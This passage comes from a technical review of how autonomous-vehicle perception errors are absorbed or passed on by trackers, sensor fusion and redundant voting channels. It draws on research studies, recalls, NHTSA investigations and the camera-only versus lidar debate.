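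To correct for perception errors, they then trained a second network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs to estimate which true states could have produced a given output. While driving, the controller acts on the riskiest of these, for example the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. This made 33 of the 45 previously unsafe scenarios (73%) safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish. In the other 12, the true state at some point lay outside the estimated range. On separate test data, the range contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

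The result depended on the steering controller. By a count of the scenarios in the paper's results table, the correction rescued all 15 with the simplest controller, 12 of 15 with another and 6 of 15 with the third. The perception models and the correction network were the same in all three groups. The 73% figure therefore describes this mix of controllers in this weather and cannot be applied to another vehicle.

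### How much detector failure a system withstands

Security researchers deliberately make detectors fail, so their experiments also measure how long a failure must last before it affects later stages of the system.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested a standard tracker on 30-frame-per-second video in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. The tracker confirmed an object after six detections and deleted it after 60 missed frames, or two seconds. If the detector missed a car, the tracker was certain to lose it too only after 60 frames. Shorter gaps made the tracker lose the car in up to about 25% of cases, because the recording vehicle might turn during the gap and the car would reappear away from its predicted position.

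Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack would have to fool the detector in over 98% of frames (59 out of 60). That figure depends heavily on how the misses are distributed over time. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 98.3% would leave only about 36% of 60-frame windows with no detection. If misses come in long runs, 60-frame gaps can occur at a far lower average miss rate.

Misplaced detections disrupted the tracker far more than missing ones did. When the detector reported the car slightly to one side of its true position for three consecutive frames, the tracker nearly always lost the real car. It treated the false shift as real movement and kept predicting positions further in that direction.

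The researchers used 20 hand-picked video clips and did not simulate a vehicle's response. Once the detector works again, the tracker needs six frames, or 0.2 s, to reconfirm the real car. In Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example, a collision becomes unavoidable only after braking has been interrupted for 0.48 s, so a planner might well avoid a collision despite the 0.2 s gap. However, the false track can last up to two seconds.

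In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how often four detectors missed manipulated stop signs at different distances on a real road. The detectors missed 5% to 71% of the time, depending on the detector and the manipulation. The team then reproduced those miss rates in a simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers. The simulated car never ran a manipulated stop sign at speeds where it stopped reliably for normal ones. Most of the misses happened far from the sign, and the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

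The researchers then produced errors that were concentrated in the distance range where detection affects braking. The results at 25 mph show how little the overall miss rate reveals:

| Detector and errors | Misses overall | Misses in the critical range | Stop signs run at 25 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, concentrated | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% |
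| YOLO v2, concentrated | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |

The second and third rows have almost the same overall miss rate, but one car stopped every time and the other failed to stop in four runs out of ten.

The tracker's settings and the braking rate also affected the outcome. With one detector and the same errors at 35 mph, the car failed to stop at the sign in 20% of runs when the tracker confirmed objects after four detections and deleted them after six misses, and in 50% when it used three detections and five misses. Both figures are for braking at 3.4 m/s², and they fell to zero at 6.0 m/s². The system masked errors in pedestrian detection less well than errors in stop-sign detection. Existing attacks on pedestrian detection caused a collision in about 47% of runs on average, and concentrated errors did so in about 82%.

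Each of these percentages comes from ten runs, and zero failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%. A more serious limitation is that the simulation dropped detections at random within each distance band. Real misses tend to come several in a row, and a tracker bridges those less well than isolated misses, so the zeros in the table may be too low.

### Commercial cars that remember signs

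Tests on production cars suggest that some systems have a much longer memory than an ordinary tracker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack had no effect in any of three runs. In the other two, it succeeded in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for academic models.

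The researchers then showed each parked car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still reacted to the missing sign after 60 seconds. They had apparently stored its position until they passed it.

A memory that stores a sign after a single detection masks missed detections well but makes false ones worse. Suppose the detector has ten chances to recognise a sign during the approach. If it has an independent 50% probability of missing a real sign each time, it misses the sign all ten times in only about one in 1,000 approaches. But if it has the same probability of seeing a sign that isn't there, the car will almost certainly store a false one. If one cause determines all ten outcomes, the probabilities of missing a real sign every time and of storing a false one are both 50%, so the memory makes no difference.

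Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. Their results leave room for doubt, because the one model without such a memory resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a model that had it. Differences between the detectors may explain as much of the low rate. The team also ran the tests at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, and recorded the sign shown on the driver's display, not the car's braking.

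### Errors that led to crashes

Road crashes show which kinds of error reach a vehicle's controls, but not what share of errors is absorbed, because nobody counts the errors that had no effect. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's account of the recall that followed, the car first detected both sections of the bus, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer detect, and braked too late for the rear section directly ahead. Cruise updated the software of 300 vehicles.

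The sensors could clearly see the rear of the bus, but the system gave more weight to its memory, which is meant to help when an object is hidden, than to correct current data. A test that only deletes detections would not have found this error.

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix struck a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, another Waymo car struck the same pickup. In its recall report, which covered 444 vehicles, Waymo attributed both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's movement, caused by the mismatch between the pickup's orientation and the tow truck's.

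Both cars ran the same software and met the same unusual object, so once the first had failed, the second was likely to fail too. If the errors had been independent, each with a one-in-a-million chance per encounter, two collisions with the same truck within minutes would have been almost impossible. Adding more vehicles with the same software increases the number of encounters without adding any protection.

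Later recalls follow a similar pattern. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after 16 collisions since 2022 with gates, chains and similar barriers, which points to a recurring weakness rather than random errors. That month, Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after one of its robotaxis in Las Vegas wrongly predicted the movement of a car slowly approaching its lane from the side.

### Why a high absorption rate can mislead

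An absorption rate is an average over all injected errors, so the most frequent kind of error dominates it. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 brief errors an hour and one persistent error every 100 hours, and the system absorbs all of the brief errors and half of the persistent ones. The absorption rate is 99.9995%, but the vehicle still gets into danger once every 200 hours on average. A test with 5,000 errors drawn at random from this mix would have about a 97.5% chance of finding no failures.

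Improving the detector can lower the absorption rate. If engineers halve the number of brief errors, the rate drops to 99.999%, although the vehicle is exactly as safe as before.

Jha and colleagues saw no failures in 5,000 random experiments, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 errors an hour would fail dangerously about every 100 minutes. The 0.06% limit also applies only to errors like those in the sample, and random bit flips have little in common with a detector's failure to recognise a towed truck.

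*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calculates the risk of each possible error in each state of the system, to show where errors would matter most. In its introductory example, a learned model estimates the angle of a pendulum from images and a controller keeps the pendulum upright. When the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push in the right direction. An estimate of 0.0 is equally far off, but the controller does nothing and the pendulum may fall.

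They then weight each state by the risk under the worst possible error minus the risk under no error. States in which failure is certain anyway get a low weight, because better perception would not help there. With 50 training examples chosen by these weights, the pendulum stayed up for all 500 time steps in every trial, compared with an average of 152 when the examples were chosen evenly. In a simulated camera-based system that helps aircraft avoid each other, their methods reduced the risk of collision by up to 37%.

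Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned an object detector using scores for collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress in simulated drives.

Targeted tests have the opposite weakness to random ones. Of the faults that Jha and colleagues selected, 82% caused hazards, but this figure does not measure how often such faults occur on the road. Estimating risk from either kind of test also requires knowing how often each type of error arises in the situations where it is dangerous, which none of these experiments measured.

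## How sensor fusion corrects, passes on or creates errors

A tracker cannot report an object that its detector never finds, and it cannot remove an error that is the same in every frame. A second sensor can help with both problems if it works on a different principle and so tends to fail at different times. But fusion can also pass one sensor's error to the planner or produce an error that no sensor made.

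### What each sensor measures

A camera records brightness and colour in high resolution, so it can read signs and traffic lights, but it does not measure distance. EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* explains that software has to estimate distance from the image, with an uncertainty that varies with lighting, texture and how unfamiliar the scene is. Darkness, bright light, and ice or snow on the lens degrade the image.

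Lidar measures distances precisely, day or night, by timing the return of laser pulses. It does not detect colour, and few of its pulses hit a distant pedestrian. Fortune (2016) noted that lidar works less well in fog, rain and snow. Radar uses radio waves, which penetrate fog much better, and measures an object's approach speed directly. Its resolution is coarse, so it can miss small moving objects and has difficulty telling a stopped car from a metal sign above the road.

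| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darkness | Degraded | Little affected | Little affected |
| Low sun ahead | Degraded | Little affected | Little affected |
| Dense fog | Degraded | Degraded | Little affected |
| Small, distant object | Often visible | Few returns | Often missed |

Lidar and radar still work well in darkness, but only radar does in dense fog. Because fog degrades both camera and lidar, a calculation that treats their errors as independent will be wrong in fog.

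### Where the data come together

Many recent systems fuse raw data or features inside one neural network. A common design converts camera and lidar data into features on a shared overhead map of the surroundings and detects objects on the merged map. The network can combine evidence that would be too weak for either sensor's own detector, such as three lidar points and a dim outline. But it produces only one list of objects, so if the car ahead is missing from it, there is no separate lidar list that might still include the car. The network may well compensate internally for a bad camera image, but as with learned trackers, engineers have to retest this for every version.

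Other systems run a separate detector for each sensor and fuse the finished detections. If the camera's detector misses a car, the lidar's box can still mask the miss, provided the fusion rule accepts it. The drawback is that each detector discards its weak evidence before fusion.

A third design uses complete, separate channels. Each has its own sensors and software and determines independently whether the vehicle should brake, and a voting rule resolves disagreements. This design preserves the most separation but also costs the most.

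*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines elements of the last two designs. Several learned models each produce an object list, and before fusion a voter excludes any list that deviates strongly from the others. When a monitor finds an object unlike those in the training data, the system switches to a fallback path without machine learning, which groups lidar points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The fallback does not share the learned models' gaps in training, but it needs a working lidar, so dirt on that sensor could affect both paths.

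### Averaging two positions

To combine two estimates of an object's position, fusion software usually weights each by the inverse of its variance:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)
σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. (The Kalman filter's correction step is the same formula, with the tracker's prediction as one of the estimates.)

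Suppose a stopped car is 30 m away. The lidar measures 30 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, while the camera's software estimates 33 m with a standard deviation of 2 m. The inverse-variance weights are 4 and 0.25, so the fused distance is 30.2 m, with a standard deviation of 0.49 m. The camera's 3 m error shifts the fused distance by less than 0.2 m, and an error that small is unlikely to change what the planner does.

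The result depends on how accurately the camera's software estimates the uncertainty of its measurements. If the software wrongly reports a standard deviation of 0.25 m, the camera's weight rises to 16 and the fused distance becomes 32.4 m, so fusion passes on 80% of the camera's error. The fused distance also comes with a standard deviation of 0.22 m, which makes an error of 2.4 m look practically impossible.

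A consistency check would detect the conflict. Given the reported uncertainties, the two readings should typically differ by about 0.56 m, but they differ by more than five times that. The check does not show which sensor is wrong. If the software keeps both readings separate, the planner receives two cars 3 m apart, an error that neither sensor made.

The formula also gives too small a standard deviation when sensors share errors. If two sensors each have a standard deviation of 1 m and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.71 m. But if 80% of each sensor's variance comes from a common cause, such as a faulty clock that gives both measurements the wrong time, averaging halves only the other 20%. The true standard deviation is then √(0.8 + 0.1), or 0.95 m, while the formula still gives 0.71 m.

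### Adding evidence that an object exists

Fusion software also has to determine whether an object is there at all. A standard method converts each sensor's probability p into log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and adds them:

L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₀)

L₀ is the log-odds that the object is there before either sensor reports. The following examples assume that the object is as likely to be there as not, so L₀ is zero.

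If the camera gives a 90% probability of an obstacle and the lidar gives 80%, the log-odds are 2.20 and 1.39, which add up to 3.58, or a probability of 97.3%. If the lidar gives only 20%, the sum is 0.81, or 69%. A planner that brakes for anything above 50% would still brake, so the camera's detection masks the lidar's miss.

One sensor's confident mistake can outweigh several correct sensors. Suppose lidar and radar each report a pedestrian with a probability of 95%, while the camera's network gives 0.1%, perhaps because it never learned to recognise people in costumes. Adding the log-odds gives 2.94 + 2.94 − 6.91 = −1.02, or a probability of 27%, and the pedestrian disappears from the fused list. Engineers can limit how much any one sensor contributes. With a limit of ±3, the result is 95%. However, the limit also reduces the influence of a sensor whose high confidence is justified.

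Adding log-odds is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent. Two networks might process the same camera image of a van with a life-sized cyclist printed on its back. If each gives a 90% probability that the cyclist is real, adding their log-odds gives 98.8%. But if the second network repeats the first one's mistake, it adds no evidence, and the probability should stay at 90%. In small image-recognition experiments, *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found that using different sensors reduced shared errors more than separate training did, but did not make the errors independent.

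### Missed against false detections

The simplest fusion rules use no probabilities. The system can accept an object if either sensor reports it, or only if both do. Suppose the camera misses a car in 5% of frames and reports a false one at a given spot on an empty road in 1%, while the figures for lidar are 10% and 2%. With independent errors, the rules give these results:

| | Camera | Lidar | Either suffices | Both must agree |
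| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed detections | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 14.5% |
| False detections | 1% | 2% | 2.98% | 0.02% |
| False detections an hour at 10 frames a second | 360 | 720 | 1,073 | 7 |

Compared with using the camera alone, accepting a detection from either sensor cuts misses to a tenth but triples false detections. Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false detections but nearly triples misses.

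Shared errors remove much of the benefit of each rule. If fog hides the car from both sensors in 1% of frames, the "either" rule misses it in at least 1%, twice the calculated rate. If both sensors mistake steam from a manhole for an object in 0.5% of frames, the "both" rule produces at least 25 times as many false detections as shown in the table.

A designer can use different rules for different actions. For example, the car might ease off the accelerator when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when both do. Slowing slightly for a false object does little harm, and if the object is real, the car has more time to brake.

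Too many false detections lead to unneeded braking, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation by the US road safety regulator into 695,000 Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically complained that the car lost 10–20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with no vehicle ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², compared with a maximum of almost 2.9 m/s² in Salay and colleagues' stopped-car example. The regulator identified no collisions and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it did not rule out a defect.

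Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The loss of radar could explain this behaviour, because the system no longer had a second sensor with which to reject the camera's false detections, but new software could also have caused it. Complaints to NHTSA later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had not gone back to radar, so software changes may have fixed most of the problem, although NHTSA noted that complaints tended to rise with publicity.

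### Collisions caused by the fusion step

In *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for collisions that a better choice between sensors would have prevented. They tested Openpilot, a driver-assistance program that fuses camera and radar detections to follow the vehicle ahead. The tests ran in a simulator, with six other vehicles on a local road and a highway.

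The researchers counted a fusion fault whenever the fused output was too far from the truth while at least one sensor's output was close enough. The tolerances were 4 m in distance, 1 m sideways and 2.5 m/s in speed. A search program varied the traffic, weather and lighting to find scenarios with many such faults and a collision. The researchers then reran each collision scenario with an ideal fusion method that always chose the sensor closest to the truth. If the car no longer crashed, they blamed the original fusion method. They had removed random communication delays from the simulation, and when they repeated 200 runs as a check, all ended the same way as before.

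Openpilot's default rule gave priority to the camera. It used the radar only if the camera was more than 50% confident that there was a vehicle ahead, or if the car was close to another vehicle at low speed. In one scenario, the car in front hit another car and blocked the road. The radar had located the obstacle accurately, but the camera's confidence was 49.9%, so the program treated the road as empty and drove into the obstacle.

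In another scenario, the camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead. Openpilot matches camera detections with radar readings to correct such errors, but here it matched the car with the reading for a pickup in the neighbouring lane, although the radar had also located the right car. As a result, Openpilot braked for a vehicle that was farther away than the one it was about to hit.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a widely used method based on a Kalman filter. It did not override the radar with camera data in this way, but it considered only vehicles already in the car's own lane. When a police car cut in from the right, the method discarded an accurate radar reading until it was too late to brake.

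The researchers found 182 distinct collisions due to fusion, 130 with the default rule and 52 with the Kalman method. They then modified the Kalman method to include vehicles moving towards the lane. Switching to this version 2.5 seconds before impact avoided 137 of the 182 collisions, with the same sensors and detectors. They tested it only on collisions they had already found, so it might cause others. Giving priority to radar would also have a drawback, because the nearest reading may come from a slow vehicle in the next lane, which the car would then never overtake.

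The 182 collisions came from a search for failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often fusion causes crashes on the road. They do show that a correct reading from a second sensor is not enough to justify credit for masking. An analyst also needs evidence that the fusion rule will use that reading.

### Fused networks with a degraded sensor

When a neural network does the fusion, researchers have no written rule to inspect, so they test it by corrupting the input. The nuScenes-C benchmark adds 20 types of corruption to the nuScenes recordings, including bad weather, sensor noise and motion blur. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a camera-lidar network with a mean average precision (mAP) of 74.9 on clean data and 68.5 on average under corruption. The maximum mAP is 100, and both missed and false detections lower it. Two older fusion networks, BEVFusion and TransFusion, scored 7.2 and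 9.7 points lower than this network under corruption.

An average loss of only 6.4 points is weak evidence of masking. The average may hide much larger losses from particular corruptions, and *MambaFusion* names snow as a limitation. The score also counts frames separately, so it does not show whether the extra misses come in runs too long for a tracker to bridge.

A test for masking would compare the fused network, with one sensor degraded, against a detector that uses only the healthy sensor. If the fused network performs worse, fusion has made detection worse, an effect known as negative fusion. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that networks that merge features into one shared map perform substantially worse when camera or lidar data are missing, corrupted or noisy.

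One likely reason is that training mostly on recordings from two working sensors does little to teach a network to manage with one. The network may then rely mainly on one sensor for part of its task. In the timing attack described earlier, for example, the lidar data could not make up for delayed camera images.

Several methods try to reduce this dependence. During training, *MambaFusion* withholds a sensor's data with a probability of 15%. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) adds modules that repair a damaged sensor's data before fusion and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses a camera, lidar or fused branch for each possible object, based on how reliable the sensors are across the whole scene and on local evidence. Choosing per object restores some of the separation between sensors, but the choice is learned and can favour the wrong sensor, as Openpilot's rule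 did.

*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) separates the features that camera and lidar have in common from those specific to each. It trains three branches: one for corrupted camera data, one for corrupted lidar data and one for when both are corrupted. The common features from the two sensors did not always fail together, even when both inputs were corrupted, so those from one sensor could sometimes replace those from the other.

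These tests all damage the sensor data. An overturned truck in clear weather produces undamaged images and lidar scans, but a network trained without examples of overturned trucks may fail to recognise it in either. A high score on corrupted data is therefore no evidence that fusion would mask that error.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types of sensor. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention". If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" According to Teslarati, he also said that safety had improved once Tesla concentrated on vision. Electrek (2025) adds that Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar.

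Cameras also have practical advantages. They are cheap and compact, and a car needs them anyway to read signs. Using fewer types of sensor also leaves less to calibrate and fuse. But the cost argument has weakened. Fortune put the price of a lidar at about $8,000 in 2016, while Uber's chief executive put a solid-state unit at $500 in the 2025 exchange with Musk.

Waymo argues for combining sensors because one type can cover for another's weaknesses. *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »* reported in August 2026 that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, believes camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before they are good enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, describes videos in which Waymo's lidar detected people about to step into the road earlier than its cameras did. Waymo selected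 those videos, so they show that lidar can mask a camera's miss but not how often it does. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo executive who presented them, said that Waymo's system can't be compared statistically with others because there are no comparable safety metrics.

Musk's question is fair, since Openpilot's fusion rule often used the reading from the wrong sensor. But when two sensors disagree about the same object, at least one of them is wrong, and removing the radar leaves any camera error in place. In all three crashes that Zhong and colleagues describe in detail, the radar reading was right and the camera reading was wrong or uncertain. Both fusion methods relied more on the camera, so the search was bound to find mostly camera errors. A system that relied more on radar would probably have crashed in other situations. Removing a sensor makes more sense if it produces many false detections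 and rarely detects anything the camera misses.

A second sensor can also reveal that the first has degraded. A camera-only car has to recognise this from the degraded images, and US investigators doubt that Tesla's system does so reliably. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

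Tesla has since updated the software that detects degraded visibility. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that crashes were under-reported, because limits in Tesla's data prevented them from being identified consistently. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and typically precedes a recall.

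In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for detection ranges in fog, smoke and glare, and for any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla dropped radar. It also demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The letter does not disclose the document's contents.

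These findings support the argument from complementary weaknesses, because glare blinds a camera but not a radar. They do not establish how many of the crashes radar would have prevented, which depends on whether the radar would have detected the vehicle ahead and whether the fusion software would have accepted that detection. The findings also include no crash rate for multi-sensor cars in the same conditions. More sensors would not solve every problem either. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) describes how both camera-only and multi-sensor vehicles fail to recognise unusual scenarios reliably.

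Camera-only driving without a human driver is now in small-scale commercial use. Tesla began service with its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so when glare blinds the cameras, the software cannot rely on alerting a driver and has to detect the problem in time and bring the car to a safe stop. Stopping also carries risk. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were standing still in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a false detection, a blinded camera or something else had stopped the cars.

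## Redundant models, voting and the assumption of independence

When engineers keep complete channels separate instead of fusing their data, they need a fixed rule to resolve disagreements. The value of such a design depends on how often the channels make the same mistake at the same time.

### Voting among parallel channels

In k-out-of-n voting, the system acts when at least k of its n channels agree. Suppose each channel only has to decide whether the car must brake hard now. It misses a real danger with probability 0.001 and raises a false alarm with the same probability. If errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

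| Channels needed to trigger braking | Missed danger | False alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single channel | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.003 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.003 | 0.000000001 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.000000004 | 0.000006 |

As with two fused sensors, two channels can mask either misses or false alarms, but not both. A two-out-of-three vote masks both but requires three sets of sensors and computers.

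Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022), in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, compared such rules for sensors and processors that break down at random. Systems that need only one working unit lasted longest, but the researchers rejected them because they have no majority with which to identify a faulty unit. A two-out-of-three vote has that majority, but without repairs it becomes less reliable than a single unit once each unit is more likely than not to have failed. At the assumed processor failure rate of one per 10,000 hours, that happens after about 6,900 hours. A two-out-of-four rule stays more reliable than a single unit for about 14,600 hours. The researchers recommend that future research on cars consider this rule more often, but leave open whether the gain in reliability justifies the extra cost.

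The calculation accounts for broken units but not for wrong answers from working ones. If four working channels split two against two, the rule in the table is to brake.

Voting among identical copies of a learned model masks a broken processor but not the model's own mistakes, because the copies give the same wrong answer to the same input. The redundant channels therefore have to differ. But Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) note in *The Safety Shell* that different perception systems often disagree about things that do not matter, and a car that stops at every disagreement will rarely finish a trip.

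### A main channel with a checker

A cheaper arrangement has one full driving channel and a checker that only judges whether the planned path is safe. If the path fails the check, a simple fallback such as emergency braking takes over. The simplest checkers use the main channel's list of objects. They can reject a bad plan, but if a pedestrian is missing from the list, a path through that pedestrian passes the check. A checker with its own perception can detect that error unless it misses the pedestrian too.

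A checker that stops the car prevents a collision but does not mask the error, because the car does not complete the trip. A false detection by the checker's own perception also ends the trip.

Hanselaar and colleagues compared several designs in simulations at 29 to 90 km/h, using errors they inserted. In one design, the planner has to avoid every object that either of two perception channels reports. Another has two additional perception channels but only one planner, and brakes by fixed rules when a path looks unsafe. In their own design, the Safety Shell, every channel can drive the whole trip. A program called an arbiter checks each channel's path against every channel's object list. It also calculates how long the car can stay on its current path before only an emergency manoeuvre would avoid the danger, so the preferred channel has some time to correct itself before another takes over.

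| Design | Collisions when the main channel misses a road user | Trips completed in that case | Collisions when two channels miss the same road user | Trips completed when the second channel reports a false pedestrian in the lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | Not applicable |
| Checker with its own perception | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planner avoids objects from both channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
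| Two additional perception channels, one planner | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All the redundant designs prevented collisions when only the main channel failed. They differed in how often the car could continue. A checker's false detection led to braking at 8 m/s², which could cause a rear-end collision.

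In one test, two channels missed the same road user, and every design with only two channels crashed every time. In another test, the two channels missed different road users, one a pedestrian and the other a car, and none of the redundant designs crashed.

The researchers decided in advance which channels would fail, so the third channel was always healthy. The results therefore show how a shared error affects each design, but not how often such errors occur. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are, or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap.

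### Outputs without a majority

Most channels produce positions, object lists or paths, and three channels will rarely produce identical ones. If the output is a single number, such as the distance to the car ahead, the voter can take the middle value, which is close to the truth whenever two of the three values are. Taking the middle does not work for paths, because if one channel steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a path halfway between them hits the obstacle.

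For object lists, the voter needs rules for deciding when two lists agree. Aslam and colleagues' monitor considers only objects inside a zone that depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. It compares their class, distance and size, with tolerances derived from a hazard analysis. In a car park test, the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in front of a Volkswagen. The camera's model reported a truck, while the lidar's model reported no vehicle. With only two models there was no majority, so the monitor triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was reasonable because the box was in the way, but the test does not show that the system can pick the right model and drive on. The researchers have not yet tested the switch to their fallback path.

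Engineers have long used two-channel comparison where stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and switched the signals to red when the results differed. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no equally safe way to respond when its two channels disagree.

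*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, the heads of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes a rule for outputs that have no majority. A primary system predicts, for example, where the lane is, and a guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If it is valid, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the prediction of a separate fallback system.

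The presentation states without proof that this rule is as good as a majority vote, but counting the ways it can fail shows why. The final output is wrong only if

- the primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it,
- the primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong, or
- the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.

Each case requires two failures, so if each system fails independently with probability ε, each case has a probability of about ε². The total is about 3ε², the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. The arrangement masks the primary's errors in the strict sense because the fallback can keep driving. However, it requires two complete predictors and a guardian, and a guardian that shares the primary's blind spots will accept the primary's mistakes.

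Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also use independence to argue against fusing all sensors in one network. In their artificial example, two sensors are easy to learn from and a third is hard, and each gives a wrong signal with probability ε. Training a network separately for each sensor and taking a majority vote gives an error on the order of ε². A single network's error stays at ε for a very long time during training, presumably because copying an easy sensor already gives the right answer in almost every training example. The sensors' errors are independent by construction, so the example shows a possible gain from separate channels but doesn't establish that real ones achieve it.

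### The case for multiplying probabilities

The usual argument for redundancy has three premises:

1. On a given occasion, each channel fails with probability p.
2. The channels fail independently.
3. The voter works correctly.

It follows that two channels fail together with probability p². If each fails once in 1,000 occasions, both fail once in a million.

Engineers can check the first premise with ordinary tests, although p is an average that depends on the mix of situations tested. The third premise is plausible when the voter only counts yes-or-no answers, but comparing object lists takes a more complex program. If that program failed once in 100,000 occasions, it would fail ten times as often as both channels would fail at once.

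The second premise comes from hardware, where parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that it does not automatically hold for software, because software failures come from design faults. Hardware can share design faults too. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

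Gottschalk and colleagues calculate what happens without the second premise. Let F₁ be 1 if the first channel fails and 0 if it does not, and define F₂ in the same way for the second channel. Both channels fail when the product F₁F₂ is 1, so

P(both fail) = E[F₁F₂] = E[F₁] E[F₂] + Cov(F₁, F₂)

E stands for the average over all occasions. Each of the two averages on the right is p. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, which are both √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

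P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

The approximation holds because 1 − p is almost 1 for a good channel. For p = 0.001, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Both channels fail | Second fails, given that the first has failed | Improvement over one channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 0.000011 | 1.1% | 91 times |
| 0.6 | 0.0006 | 60% | 1.7 times |

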